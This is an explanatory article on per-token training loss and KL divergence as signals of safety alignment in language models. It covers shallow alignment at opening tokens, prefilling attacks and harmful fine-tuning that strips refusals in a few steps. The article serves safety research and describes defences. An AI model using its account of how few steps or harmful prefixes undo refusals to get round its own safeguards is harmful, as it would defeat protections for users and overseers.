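# Per-token training loss on harmful and benign responses as a safety signal

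## How per-token loss is measured on a response

Per-token loss measures how improbable a token (a small piece of text) is according to a language model, given all the text before it. Developers train language models by reducing this loss over enormous amounts of text. Safety researchers also use it to test finished models, by comparing a model's loss on responses that help with dangerous requests, responses that refuse them, and responses to ordinary questions. If safety training has made dangerous responses improbable, the loss on them should be high, and if later training has undone that, the loss should fall again. Most of the difficulty is in choosing which losses to compare.

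### Tokens, models and refusals

A language model processes text as tokens, such as short words, fragments of longer words and punctuation marks. At each point in a text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To produce a reply, software picks one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) divide the training of a chat model into three stages. Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next token across a vast corpus, much of it from the web. Instruction tuning continues this next-token training on a smaller set of instructions paired with good answers. Preference alignment uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better, and trains the model to favour the better one. Fine-tuning means further training of an existing model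 on a smaller dataset. A base model is one that has only been pretrained. An aligned model has also had the later training, which is meant to make it helpful and have it decline harmful requests.

The textbook illustrates the last stage with the question of how to embezzle money. One answer is a refusal, which states that embezzling is a felony and declines to help. The other recommends starting with fake expense reports. This is a harmful response, meaning one that complies with a harmful request. A benign response is an ordinary answer to a harmless request. Developers can teach a model to refuse with surprisingly little data. An earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes an experiment by Bianchi and colleagues in which adding 500 safety examples to a large instruction-tuning set substantially reduced a model's harmfulness.

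### From probabilities to a loss

Write $x$ for the prompt and $y_1, y_2, \dots$ for the tokens of the response. The loss on token $t$ is

$$\ell_t = -\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the response tokens before position $t$. With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat. A token with probability 1 has a loss of zero, a token with probability 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 nats, and a token with probability 0.01 has a loss of 4.61. Only the token that actually comes next enters the formula.

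The researcher supplies both the prompt and a finished response, so the model doesn't need to generate any text. At each position, the model conditions on the actual earlier tokens, even where it would have predicted different ones. Jurafsky and Martin call this teacher forcing. It lets a researcher measure the loss on text that an aligned model would almost never produce. However, the loss on token 30 of a harmful response is measured with 29 tokens of compliance already in the context, a situation the model would normally have avoided by refusing.

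Suppose the request is the one about embezzlement, the response opens with "Sure, here is how", and an aligned model assigns these (invented) probabilities:

| Token | Probability | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| , | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| here | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| is | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| how | 0.20 | 1.61 |

The losses sum to 7.24 nats, nearly two-thirds of which comes from the word "Sure". This sum is the negative natural logarithm of the probability of the whole string, 0.00072, which is the product of the five token probabilities. The mean loss is 1.45 nats per token. Raising *e* to the mean gives a perplexity of 4.25, which means the model's average uncertainty was about the same as in an even choice among 4.25 tokens.

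A long text is nearly always less probable than a short one because every additional token multiplies in another probability below one. Jurafsky and Martin give this as the reason for normalising by length. "Response loss" below therefore means the mean over a response's tokens unless a sum is stated. However, the mean can hide a large change in a few tokens. If the example continues for 95 more tokens at 0.5 nats each, its mean loss falls to 0.55 nats. A model that gives "Sure" a probability of 0.90 instead of 0.01 lowers the mean by 0.90 nats over the five-token opening, but by only 0.045 nats over all 100 tokens. The mean can thus barely change even when the model would comply with most requests it previously refused. This matters because safety training concentrates on the opening tokens.

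A researcher averaging loss over a dataset faces the same choice, and can either average the mean losses of the responses or pool all their tokens. If a ten-token response has a mean loss of 2.0 and a ninety-token response has a mean loss of 1.0, averaging the two means gives 1.5, while pooling the tokens gives 1.1 because the long response supplies most of them. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues, 2025) writes the conventional training loss in the pooled form. The documentation for Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, a widely used training tool, defines the loss as a sum, but the tool logs a mean. Two papers that report "the loss on harmful responses" can therefore be reporting different quantities.

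### Why the prompt stays out of the average

Researchers normally count the loss on response tokens only, though the prompt remains in the model's context and affects every prediction. Hugging Face's trainer excludes prompt tokens from the loss by default when the data comes as prompts and completions. Software marks each excluded position with the label −100, and the loss function skips it.

Developers have given several reasons for leaving prompt tokens out of the training loss. *Jais and Jais-chat* (2023), which describes a pair of Arabic-centred models, says that masking the prompt keeps short responses from being penalised. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that training on prompts wastes learning signal and can lead a model to memorise them. These reasons are weaker than the near-universal use of masking suggests. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024)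 proposes including the instruction in the loss and leaving out only the fixed template markers that separate the speakers. Chatterjee and colleagues fine-tuned five models on three datasets with many weightings of prompt and response. Giving the prompt some weight produced the best result in 43 of 75 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark.

The case for excluding prompt tokens is much stronger for measurement than for training, and it doesn't depend on which recipe trains the better model. The predictability of the user's words has no bearing on how the model would answer them, and harmful requests are often strangely worded. Adding a 20-token prompt at 3 nats per token to the five-token example raises the mean from 1.45 to 2.69 without changing the model's tendency to comply.

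The prompt, including any system instructions and template markers, affects the loss because it is part of the response's context. In Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, the same GPT-2 model scores a perplexity of 19.44 on encyclopaedia text when the evaluation cuts the text into separate blocks, and 16.44 when overlapping windows supply more preceding text. The difference is 0.17 nats per token, from the evaluation procedure alone. A loss gap of that size between two papers' harmful responses would mean little if the papers had formatted their prompts differently.

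### Training loss and loss on held-out text

Training loss is the loss on the examples used to fit the model. Because the optimiser updates the model to lower this loss, it falls whether the model picks up a general habit or merely memorises the examples. Loss on held-out text, which is not used for training, can be used to distinguish the two. If someone fine-tunes a model on 100 harmful answers and the loss on those 100 falls, they know the training worked, but they need to measure the loss on other harmful answers to find out whether harmful answers in general have become more probable.

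The loss curve logged during training is a poor measure of the model's loss at any one step. Hugging Face's trainer logs the average loss over an interval of training, so each point mixes several batches of data and several slightly different versions of the model. A cleaner method is to take a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model saved at one step, and compute its loss on a fixed set of responses without updating it.

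Even then, a model has sometimes trained on "held-out" data. Jurafsky and Martin describe data contamination, in which part of a public test set ends up in the training data. This can also happen with public lists of harmful requests, and a model that has trained on those requests paired with refusals will look better defended against them than against new ones.

### Three comparisons

Whether a loss of 1.45 nats is high depends on what it is compared with, so a single loss figure is almost useless for judging safety. Safety papers use three comparisons that are easy to confuse.

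| Comparison | Held constant | Free to vary |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful against benign responses | Model | Request and response |
| Harmful response against refusal | Model and request | Response |
| One response under two models or checkpoints | Request and response | Model |

The loss gap is the loss on harmful responses minus the loss on a stated comparison set, both measured under the same model. The first two rows of the table give loss gaps. The last row gives a loss change, which is the difference in loss on the same response between two models.

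Comparing a harmful response with a refusal of the same request comes closest to the choice an aligned model faces, and preference pairs like the embezzlement answers already provide such comparisons. But refusals are short and formulaic. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that, on 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma-7b-1.1-IT with "I am unable" in 96.7%. Stock phrases like these have low loss. Comparing summed losses favours the refusal because it is short, while comparing mean losses can favour a long harmful answer whose later tokens are easy to predict from its earlier ones. Comparing the same number of opening tokens from each response reduces both problems.

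Running the same response through two models removes differences between texts. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) compares an aligned model's probabilities with a base model's at each position of a safe response to locate the tokens that matter for safety. Some of the difference in probabilities reflects authorship, because the responses came from an aligned model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and models tend to assign high probability to their own output. The two models also differ in more than safety, because post-training changes other things too, including chat format and tone.

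The two models must also split text into tokens the same way. Jurafsky and Martin warn that perplexities are hard to compare across tokenizers because the number of tokens in the denominator changes.

### What else can produce a gap between harmful and benign text

The natural comparison is between harmful and benign responses, but it is easy to misread because the two sets of texts can differ in almost every way. Averaging over tokens only partly corrects for differences in length, because later tokens have more context, which usually lowers loss, as the GPT-2 figures show. Style affects loss too, so a terse list of steps and a chatty paragraph on the same subject have different losses. Loss also varies by subject, since training data contains far more text about cooking than about nerve agents.

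Who wrote the text may matter more than any of these. Qi and colleagues took their harmful answers from a jailbroken GPT-3.5-Turbo, but the models they studied were versions of Llama and Gemma. This is only a limited problem for their main comparisons, which run the same text through two models. It would be a serious problem when comparing the loss on those answers with the loss on benign answers that Llama had written itself, since the harmful answers would look improbable partly because a different model wrote them.

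Some content is unpredictable for any model. If each digit of a random telephone number is its own token, each has an average loss of at least 2.30 nats (the logarithm of ten). If ten such digits appear in a hundred-token response whose other tokens average 0.5 nats, the mean rises to 0.68. Harmful responses full of quantities, invented names or account numbers will therefore show a loss gap that safety training did not cause.

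The remedy is to use matched controls. The simplest kind pairs each harmful response with a benign one by the same author, of similar length and format, and on a related subject. For example, a response on how to break into a house might be paired with one on how to fit a better lock. The subjects can never match completely, because the difference in content is what makes one response harmful.

A researcher can also measure the loss on both sets under the base model and subtract it from the loss under the aligned model. Suppose harmful responses average 1.3 nats under the base model and 2.0 under the aligned one, while matched benign responses go from 1.2 to 1.0. The gap between the two sets grows from 0.1 to 1.0 nats, and the increase of 0.9 is the part to attribute to post-training. The loss on the telephone digits largely cancels, because they were just as unpredictable under the base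 model.

A stricter control fixes the text and varies the prompt. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) computes a "refusal loss", which is the loss on the fixed sentence "I can't fulfill that request." after different prompts. A lower loss means the model is more likely to refuse that prompt in those words. Because the sentence never changes, its length, style, authorship and vocabulary can't explain a difference in loss between two prompts. However, a model that usually refuses in other words, such as Gemma with "I am unable", could refuse nearly everything and still assign a low probability to "I can't". Refusal loss is therefore better suited to comparing prompts under one model than to comparing models. As a check, the paper also counts how often the model refuses when it generates freely.

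### Loss on one token against KL divergence

Every measure so far ignores the probabilities of the tokens that did not come next. KL divergence takes them all into account. For two next-token distributions $P$ and $Q$ in the same context,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v)\,\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

with the sum running over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The logarithm in each term is the loss on $v$ under $Q$ minus the loss on $v$ under $P$. So KL divergence is a loss change averaged over all possible next tokens, with $P$'s probabilities as the weights. It is zero when the distributions agree and positive otherwise.

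Take a three-word vocabulary and the first position after a harmful request:

| Next token | Aligned model | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Sorry | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Sure | 0.02 | 0.38 |

If the reference refusal starts with "I", the loss on that token is 0.51 nats in both columns and the loss change is exactly zero, even though the chance of opening with "Sure" has risen from one in fifty to more than one in three. The KL divergence is 1.06 nats. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that, in training, a loss on target refusal tokens is a sparse signal, whereas a frozen aligned model's whole distribution also contains information about which other tokens are safe and by how much. It therefore uses KL divergence from that frozen model as its safety objective.

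The KL divergence between two models depends on which model comes first. Suppose an aligned model gives a refusing token a probability of 0.99 and a complying token 0.01, and fine-tuning changes both to 0.5. The divergence is 0.64 nats with the aligned model first, the order Yi and colleagues use. It is 1.61 nats with the fine-tuned model first, the order Qi and colleagues use to track fine-tuning, because the complying token's weight rises from 0.01 to 0.5.

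KL divergence has no sign, so a move towards refusal and a move towards compliance can have the same value. It can also stay small when a rare token becomes much more likely. If fine-tuning raises the probability of opening a reply with "Sure" from 0.0001 to 0.01, the divergence with the aligned model as the first argument is only about 0.009 nats. The loss on "Sure" drops by 4.61 nats, and the model now opens with it once in a hundred attempts instead of once in ten thousand.

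## Where in a response the loss separates harmful from safe text

In Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-IT, safety training raises the loss on a harmful response mostly at the first few tokens. Later tokens stay almost as probable as they were in the base model. Qi and colleagues argued this in 2024 and called it shallow safety alignment. Newer models fit this description less well, partly because many no longer open with a refusal.

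### The first few tokens

To find where in a response safety training changes a model's predictions, Qi and colleagues took the 330 instructions in HEx-PHI, a benchmark covering 11 kinds of misuse, and paired each with a harmful answer from their jailbroken GPT-3.5-Turbo. They gave every pair to an aligned model and its base model, and computed the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at each position in the answer. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than afterwards. Later in the answer, with many tokens of compliance already in the context, the aligned model predicted much the same next tokens as the base model, which had no safety training.

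KL divergence doesn't show the direction of a change, so this result alone doesn't show that the harmful tokens became less probable. The loss provides further evidence. Before Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful answers, its loss on them was also much higher on the first few tokens than on later ones. But the opening of almost any response is hard to predict, with or without safety training. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) ran the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. For both kinds of response, the mean probability of the actual next token rose sharply after the opening and then levelled off at roughly 0.5. An aligned model's loss would therefore fall over the course of a harmful response even if safety training had no effect,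 so researchers still need to compare it with the base model's loss.

### Base models can already finish a refusal

The opening matters so much because a base model can already finish a refusal once it has started one. Qi and colleagues supplied the first words of each reply and let the model write the rest. The table gives the percentage of replies that GPT-4 classified as harmful.

| Supplied opening | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
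|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

The aligned versions scored 0% and 2.1% with no opening supplied. A five-word opening therefore brings a model with no safety training to about the same score as an aligned one. "I apologize" works less well, presumably because the model can still comply after saying it.

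Safety training can therefore get most of its measurable benefit by making one kind of opening probable. The experiment shows only that this shortcut exists. The evidence that real models learned it is the KL pattern and the fact that Llama-2-7B-Chat starts 96.1% of its replies to these instructions with one of two refusal phrases.

### How a long response hides its first token

Qi and colleagues explain the weakness by splitting the probability of a response in two:

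$$P(\text{response}) = P(\text{first token}) \times P(\text{rest} \mid \text{first token})$$

Both factors are also conditional on the request. In the extreme case, safety training sets the first factor to zero and leaves the second at one. The model then never produces the harmful response by itself, but it would finish it every time if given the first token.

Suppose a harmful response has 50 tokens, and each of the last 49 has a probability of 0.8. The table compares two hypothetical ways safety training could make the response less probable.

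| | First token | Each later token | Mean loss (nats) | Summed loss on the last 49 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.23 | 10.9 |
| Only the first token changes | 0.001 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 10.9 |
| Only the later tokens change | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.36 | 17.5 |

Cutting the first token's probability from 0.5 to 0.001 raises its loss by 6.2 nats and makes the whole response 500 times less probable, but the mean loss rises only from 0.23 to 0.36. A second model that instead gives a slightly lower probability to every later token has the same mean loss to two decimal places, so the mean alone can't distinguish the two. Once the first token is in place, the model changed only at that token is exactly as likely as before to continue with the harmful text, while the model changed at the later tokens is about 700 times less likely to produce that particular continuation.

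One remedy is to report the loss on the opening tokens separately, though the first token alone may not be enough. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) examined the 91 refusals that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave to a set of harmful requests when it always chose the most probable next token. Of these, 87 began "I'm sorry, but I". In the examples the paper traces, "sorry" is the third token and the word that declines, such as "cannot", is the seventh. An offer of help can also begin with "I", so measuring the loss on only the first token could miss a change that measuring it on the first seven would catch.

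### Why training changes so little after the opening

Qi and colleagues trace the pattern to the examples used in safety training. People writing example refusals naturally refuse from the start, rather than partway through a harmful answer such as a recipe for a weapon. Reinforcement learning has a similar limitation because it scores responses that the model itself generates. Once the model nearly always opens with a refusal, it hardly ever generates a harmful opening, so training rarely penalizes what it would write after one.

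Lyu and colleagues add an explanation based on the gradient, which determines how far a training step moves the model. They start from what they call autoregressive consistency, the tendency of a model to continue in the direction a text has already taken. If the base model already gives the later words of a refusal a probability near one, those words have almost no loss left to reduce. The gradient of the loss with respect to the correct token's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) has size $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. This size is 0.99 for a refusal opening with a probability of 0.01 and 0.05 for a later word with a probability of 0.95, so training on the full refusal mostly teaches the opening.

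The theorem from Lyu and colleagues assumes that later tokens are nearly certain, but their measurements don't show that. At a probability of 0.5 the gradient is still half its maximum, so later tokens should receive a weaker push rather than none. They acknowledge this and describe the measurements as support for a softer version of the assumption. The theorem also describes the gradient at the start of training, before the model has changed. It gives a good reason to expect more change in the opening tokens, but it doesn't by itself explain why later tokens change so little.

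### Moving the change to later tokens

If the training examples cause the effect, different examples should shift it. Qi and colleagues built what they call safety recovery examples, which begin with part of a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal so abruptly that the text isn't coherent. They further trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 sets, each containing an instruction, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time the refusal came first, as in ordinary safety training, and otherwise it followed between 1 and 100 tokens of the harmful answer. To keep the model useful, they also included harmless instructions paired with the model's original answers.

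The training loss counted only the refusal, with the harmful tokens before it left in the context, so the objective did not directly penalize harmful tokens. The model learned to give a refusal word a high probability in the middle of a harmful answer, which lowered the probability of the next harmful token because probabilities sum to one. If a refusal word takes 0.9 of the probability at some position and every other token's probability shrinks in proportion, the loss on the harmful token rises by 2.3 nats.

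After this training, the KL divergence from the base model was much higher on the later tokens of harmful answers. The model's win rate on a general test of helpfulness fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. The next table gives the attack success rates, in per cent, that Qi and colleagues measured.

| Condition | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 harmful tokens already in the reply | 42.1 | 2.8 |
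| 40 harmful tokens already in the reply | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Optimised text added to HEx-PHI requests | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Altered sampling settings on HEx-PHI requests | 54.9 | 11.3 |

The results in the first two rows are the least surprising because those conditions closely resemble the training examples. The last two rows are better evidence that later changes in probability affect behaviour more generally, but the improvement there is smaller.

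More recently, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) measured the change in loss directly in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*. They took versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B whose safety behaviour other developers had removed, and retrained them with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference alignment. They then calculated how much the loss on each token of 200 unsafe responses had changed. Between positions 20 and 100, the loss rose by an average of 3.3 nats under standard DPO and 9.0 nats under a staged version, which orders the examples from easy to hard and updates the reference model between stages.

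Even the smaller figure means that each token is about 27 times less probable, well beyond the start of the response. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that preference training always affects only the first few words. A likely reason is that DPO trains on complete unsafe responses, so their later tokens contribute to the gradient even if the model would never have generated them. The comparison also starts from a model whose refusals were removed, whereas Qi and colleagues' starts from one that never had them.

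The rise in loss came with better behaviour, though the improvement was smaller than the size of the rise might suggest. When the researchers forced replies to begin with harmful text, the average attack success rate across the three models was 45.3% after standard DPO and 22.6% after the staged version. A model can make one harmful text thousands of times less probable per token and still write a different one. DPO may also lower the probability of benign text, so the loss figures would be easier to interpret alongside the same calculation on matched benign responses.

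### Detecting harmful requests from the first token

If safety training acts mainly on the opening of a response, a model's first-token prediction should indicate how it has classified the request. *SDialog* (2025), a paper on a toolkit for building and studying dialogue systems, reports that the most probable first token on harmful requests was "I", with an average probability of 0.95. On harmless requests it was "Here", at only 0.26, because useful answers can start in many ways. A refusal can therefore have a lower first-token loss than a good answer to a harmless request, which is another reason to compare responses to the same request.

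Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge*, built a detector from the whole first-token distribution. They found the 500 tokens whose probabilities differed most between harmful and harmless requests, including many the model would almost never choose. The detector flags a new request if the model gives those tokens probabilities similar to the ones it gives them for known harmful requests. It classified 96.6% of requests correctly using the first position alone, 92.2% using only the second, and 84.5% using only the third. Adding the later positions to the first didn't improve accuracy.

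The decline fits the shallow pattern well. A comparison within one model family also suggests that the signal comes from training after pretraining. Average accuracy was 68.4% on the base Gemma-7B and 94.0% on the instruction-tuned Gemma-7B-it. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to safety alignment, but the tuned model had also learned to follow instructions and hold a conversation, and the comparison can't separate the effects of these changes.

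The detector was less reliable when it used only refusal words, notably on Mistral and Qwen2-7B. Loss on a single reference refusal uses even less of the distribution.

However, a model's first-token probabilities can indicate that a request is harmful even when the model complies with it. In Lee and colleagues' tests without a defence, Gemma-7B-it complied with 438 of 520 harmful requests from one benchmark, according to an automated judge. The detector still identified about 91% of the benchmark's requests from that model's first-token probabilities.

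Predicting the model's behaviour is harder. *ForeSight* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared two detectors that forecast whether a completed response will be harmful. One uses output scores from the start of generation. The other, which the paper introduces, uses the model's internal activations just after the first token. Both were scored by F1, a measure out of 100 that penalises missed cases and false alarms. Averaged over five benchmarks, the output-score detector reached 54 on Llama-3.1-8B and 49 on Qwen3-8B, while the activation detector reached 73 and 77. The detectors differ in other ways too, but the result suggests that early output probabilities lack much of the information the model's activations contain about the coming response.

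### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, so the first token they generate usually belongs to the reasoning. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) sampled replies to harmful requests from two such models, the 7B and 8B distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1. The vast majority began with a word like "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model eventually refused. The loss on "Okay" is therefore low whether a refusal or a harmful answer follows, so first-token loss is almost no help in predicting which it will be.

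The first token a model would normally produce is uninformative, but changing it can still affect whether the response is harmful. When Yang and colleagues forced the 8B model to begin with a single safety-related token, such as "Safety", its harmful response rate on one benchmark fell from 37.4% to 4.5%. The 7B model's rate fell from 49.2% to 20.1%. Longer safety openings were not consistently better, and an eight-token opening made both models refuse far more harmless requests. The 8B model's refusal rate on those requests rose from 5.2% to 22.4%.

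Where the distributions separate depends on what the developer trained the model to do. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that assesses a conversation before deciding whether to help. The KL divergence between this model and an unaligned model that uses the same format was spread across the assessment, peaked near the token that gives the decision, and then faded. Both models also differed sharply from the base model at the first token, because the base model starts answering at once. A researcher who compared the aligned model only with the base model could easily mistake this difference in format for a safety effect.

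*DeShortcut-Align* (2026) measures how far safety-trained models diverge from their base model along whole chains of reasoning. The divergence was low or steadily falling for two existing safety-training methods, STAR-1 and SafeChain, which *DeShortcut-Align* interprets as shallow alignment, and stayed higher for its own method. But when Yang and colleagues tested STAR-1 and SafeChain on three models, harmful response rates on direct requests were at most 0.3% with STAR-1 and between 22.3% and 41.2% with SafeChain. The two papers may not have used the same models, so their results don't clearly contradict each other, but the difference is a strong reason not to rank models by how long their divergence lasts.

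Much of the divergence between a model and a safer teacher may not concern safety. *EOPSA* (2026), which trains a model to imitate such a teacher's predictions, sorts the tokens on which the two differ into classes. The classes it considers critical to safety make up 29.0% of these tokens and account for 48.3% of the total KL divergence. The other 51.7% comes from function words and other tokens that the paper treats as stylistic noise.

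Position and vocabulary are also hard to separate, because certain words nearly always appear in the same place. To adjust for position, *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calculates the average divergence at each of the first 512 positions. For each word, it then averages those position values over the places where the word occurs and subtracts the result from the word's own average divergence. If "Okay" has a large divergence only because it comes first, little should remain after the subtraction. The same adjustment would work for changes in loss.

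A reasoning model's response also has two parts, the reasoning and the final answer, which a single average loss combines. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *SAVeR²* that the reasoning can expose harmful details even when the final answer refuses, so their training method also rewards reasoning that is free of malicious content. For loss, part of the problem is length. If the reasoning is 1,000 tokens long and the refusal is 30, the reasoning makes up 97% of the tokens in the average. Measuring the two parts separately avoids this, as does measuring the tokens around the decision to refuse or comply, if the format marks where that decision occurs.

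### Models that give a safe partial answer

Some newer models can answer a dangerous request in part, rather than only complying fully or refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the method that OpenAI used for GPT-5. The model first learns to choose between a direct answer, a "safe-completion" that stays general and leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the reward is the final answer's helpfulness score multiplied by its safety score, both from 0 to 1. A detailed but clearly dangerous answer gets a reward of 0, while a safe answer with a helpfulness of 0.6 gets 0.6.

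Their main example is a technical question about igniting fireworks from a distance. OpenAI's earlier model o3, which had learned to refuse, answered a neutral wording in full but gave a one-line refusal when a more suspicious wording asked for the same information. GPT-5 opened its reply to the neutral wording with "Sorry" and declined to give specifications. It then discussed safety standards, suggested certified equipment and offered a checklist of questions for suppliers. Loss on the first few tokens would reflect the refusal but not the rest of the answer.

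In other cases the opening may not differ. OpenAI's policy allows a broad overview of how car thieves operate but not instructions that would make a theft materially easier. A permitted overview and a harmful manual could share their first paragraph and differ only once the manual names a tool or gives a step. A researcher could usefully compare the loss on two such answers to the same question at the tokens where the forbidden detail begins. Those tokens are often names and quantities, so the researcher would again have to subtract the base model's loss.

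The reward does put training pressure on those later tokens. If a model often begins an acceptable answer and sometimes goes on to give dangerous detail, it generates text that the reward penalises. This rarely happens once a model opens every risky reply with a refusal. In a controlled comparison with refusal training, Yuan and colleagues found that safe-completion training produced safer answers to requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and about equally safe answers to openly malicious ones. Because whole answers were graded, these results are consistent with a change in later tokens, but a model that had only become better at choosing a cautious approach at the start could earn the same grades.

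## How the loss on harmful responses changes during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning an aligned model on harmful responses lowers its loss on them, starting with the opening tokens, where safety training had raised the loss most. This pattern follows largely from the form of the loss function and helps explain how a few training steps can undo a model's refusals. Fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes weakens refusals in the same way.

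### The push on a single token

A model computes a logit $z_v$, or raw score, for every token $v$ in its vocabulary and converts the logits to probabilities with $p_v = e^{z_v} / \sum_u e^{z_u}$. If the next token in the training text is $y$, the loss is

$$\ell = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_u e^{z_u}$$

and its derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_y} = p_y - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_v} = p_v \quad \text{for } v \neq y.$$

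Gradient descent raises the target token's logit in proportion to $1 - p_y$, where $p_y$ is the target's probability, and lowers every other logit in proportion to that token's probability. Suppose an aligned model gives "I", the start of a refusal, a probability of 0.95 and "Sure" 0.001, and the harmful answer begins with "Sure". Training on this example raises the logit for "Sure" in proportion to 0.999 and lowers the logit for "I" in proportion to 0.95, so the model becomes less likely to refuse even though the training data contains no refusals.

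The next table follows an invented model with only two possible opening tokens, "Sure" and "I". Each step changes the two logits by exactly the size of the push.

| Steps taken | Probability of "Sure" | Loss on "Sure" (nats) | Next push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.999 |
| 1 | 0.007 | 4.92 | 0.993 |
| 2 | 0.051 | 2.98 | 0.949 |
| 3 | 0.264 | 1.33 | 0.736 |
| 4 | 0.610 | 0.49 | 0.390 |

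The first two fine-tuning steps remove more than half of the loss on the opening token, but the model would still open with "Sure" only 5% of the time. After two more steps, it would do so more than half the time. Loss on the opening token can therefore show a change well before it is obvious in a small sample of replies.

In a real model, training changes weights that affect the logits in every context, so a step on one response also changes the loss on others. *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le et al., 2026) extends an analysis by Ren and Sutherland that splits this effect into three factors. The first is the push the training tokens give the logits. The second is how strongly the loss on the other response depends on its own logits. The third is how much a weight change that moves the logits in one context also moves them in the other. This third factor is presumably large for the openings of two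 harmful answers, because an aligned model responds to both requests with much the same refusal.

### Six steps of harmful fine-tuning

Qi and colleagues measured this process on Llama-2-7B-Chat. They fine-tuned it on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers, with a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ and a batch size of 64. At each position they recorded the size of the gradient that the loss produced in the model's weights. Like the initial loss, it was much larger over the first few tokens than later on. The attack success rate on HEx-PHI rose within a few steps:

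| Gradient steps | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 22.4 |
| 4 | 76.4 |
| 6 | 87.9 |

Six batches of 64 contain at most 384 examples, so training used each answer no more than about four times. Such a large change in behaviour after so little training would be hard to explain if the model had to learn the content of harmful answers from scratch. A model that can already continue a harmful answer only needs to become more likely to start one.

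To see which predictions had changed, Qi and colleagues used each fine-tuned checkpoint to generate answers to the HEx-PHI requests. They then computed the checkpoint's KL divergence from the original aligned model at each token of those answers. The divergence grew fastest at the early tokens. However, the answers differ between checkpoints, so these curves mix changes in prediction with changes in text. The loss curves use fixed text, but that text is the training data, so the loss could have fallen because of memorisation.

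Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, fine-tuned an aligned Llama-2-7B on purely harmful data and also measured its loss on harmful answers left out of the training. The held-out loss fell in much the same way as the training loss, and the model's replies became more harmful. Both sets of answers came from the BeaverTails dataset, so the result shows that the drop in loss extends to similar harmful answers, but not that it extends equally to every kind of misuse.

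Large gradients on the opening tokens don't establish that those tokens cause the model to stop refusing. An answer might have five opening tokens and 200 later ones, and 200 small gradients can add up to more than five large ones. The position curves show only where the gradient per token is largest. Testing whether the opening tokens are the cause requires changing the training at those positions.

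### Why harmless data can weaken refusals

Qi and colleagues found a similar gradient pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on two harmless tasks, summarising dialogues (the Samsum dataset) and turning questions into database queries (SQL Create Context). They attribute the large early gradients to a mismatch in style. The aligned model assigns high probability to openings such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the training answers start with the summary or the query itself. The first token of a training answer is therefore improbable and produces a large gradient for reasons unrelated to safety.

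They hypothesize that these large early updates also disturb the openings of replies to harmful requests. The timing fits this hypothesis, because almost nine-tenths of the rise in attack success rate came in the first ten steps. In those steps, the rate rose from 1.5% to 13.6% with the database task and to 22.1% with the dialogues. After more than 600 steps, it was 14.9% and 25.5%.

A test of learning-rate warm-up gives stronger support. Warm-up raises the learning rate gradually, here over the first ten steps, so the early updates are smaller. It cut the final attack success rate from 23.4% to 3.8% on Samsum and from 15.4% to 3.3% on the database task, with almost no change in task performance. With the 100 harmful examples, the rate was about the same without warm-up (88.9%) as with it (89.4%). This makes sense if harmless data damages refusals mainly through a few oversized updates, while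 harmful data keeps pushing the model toward compliance.

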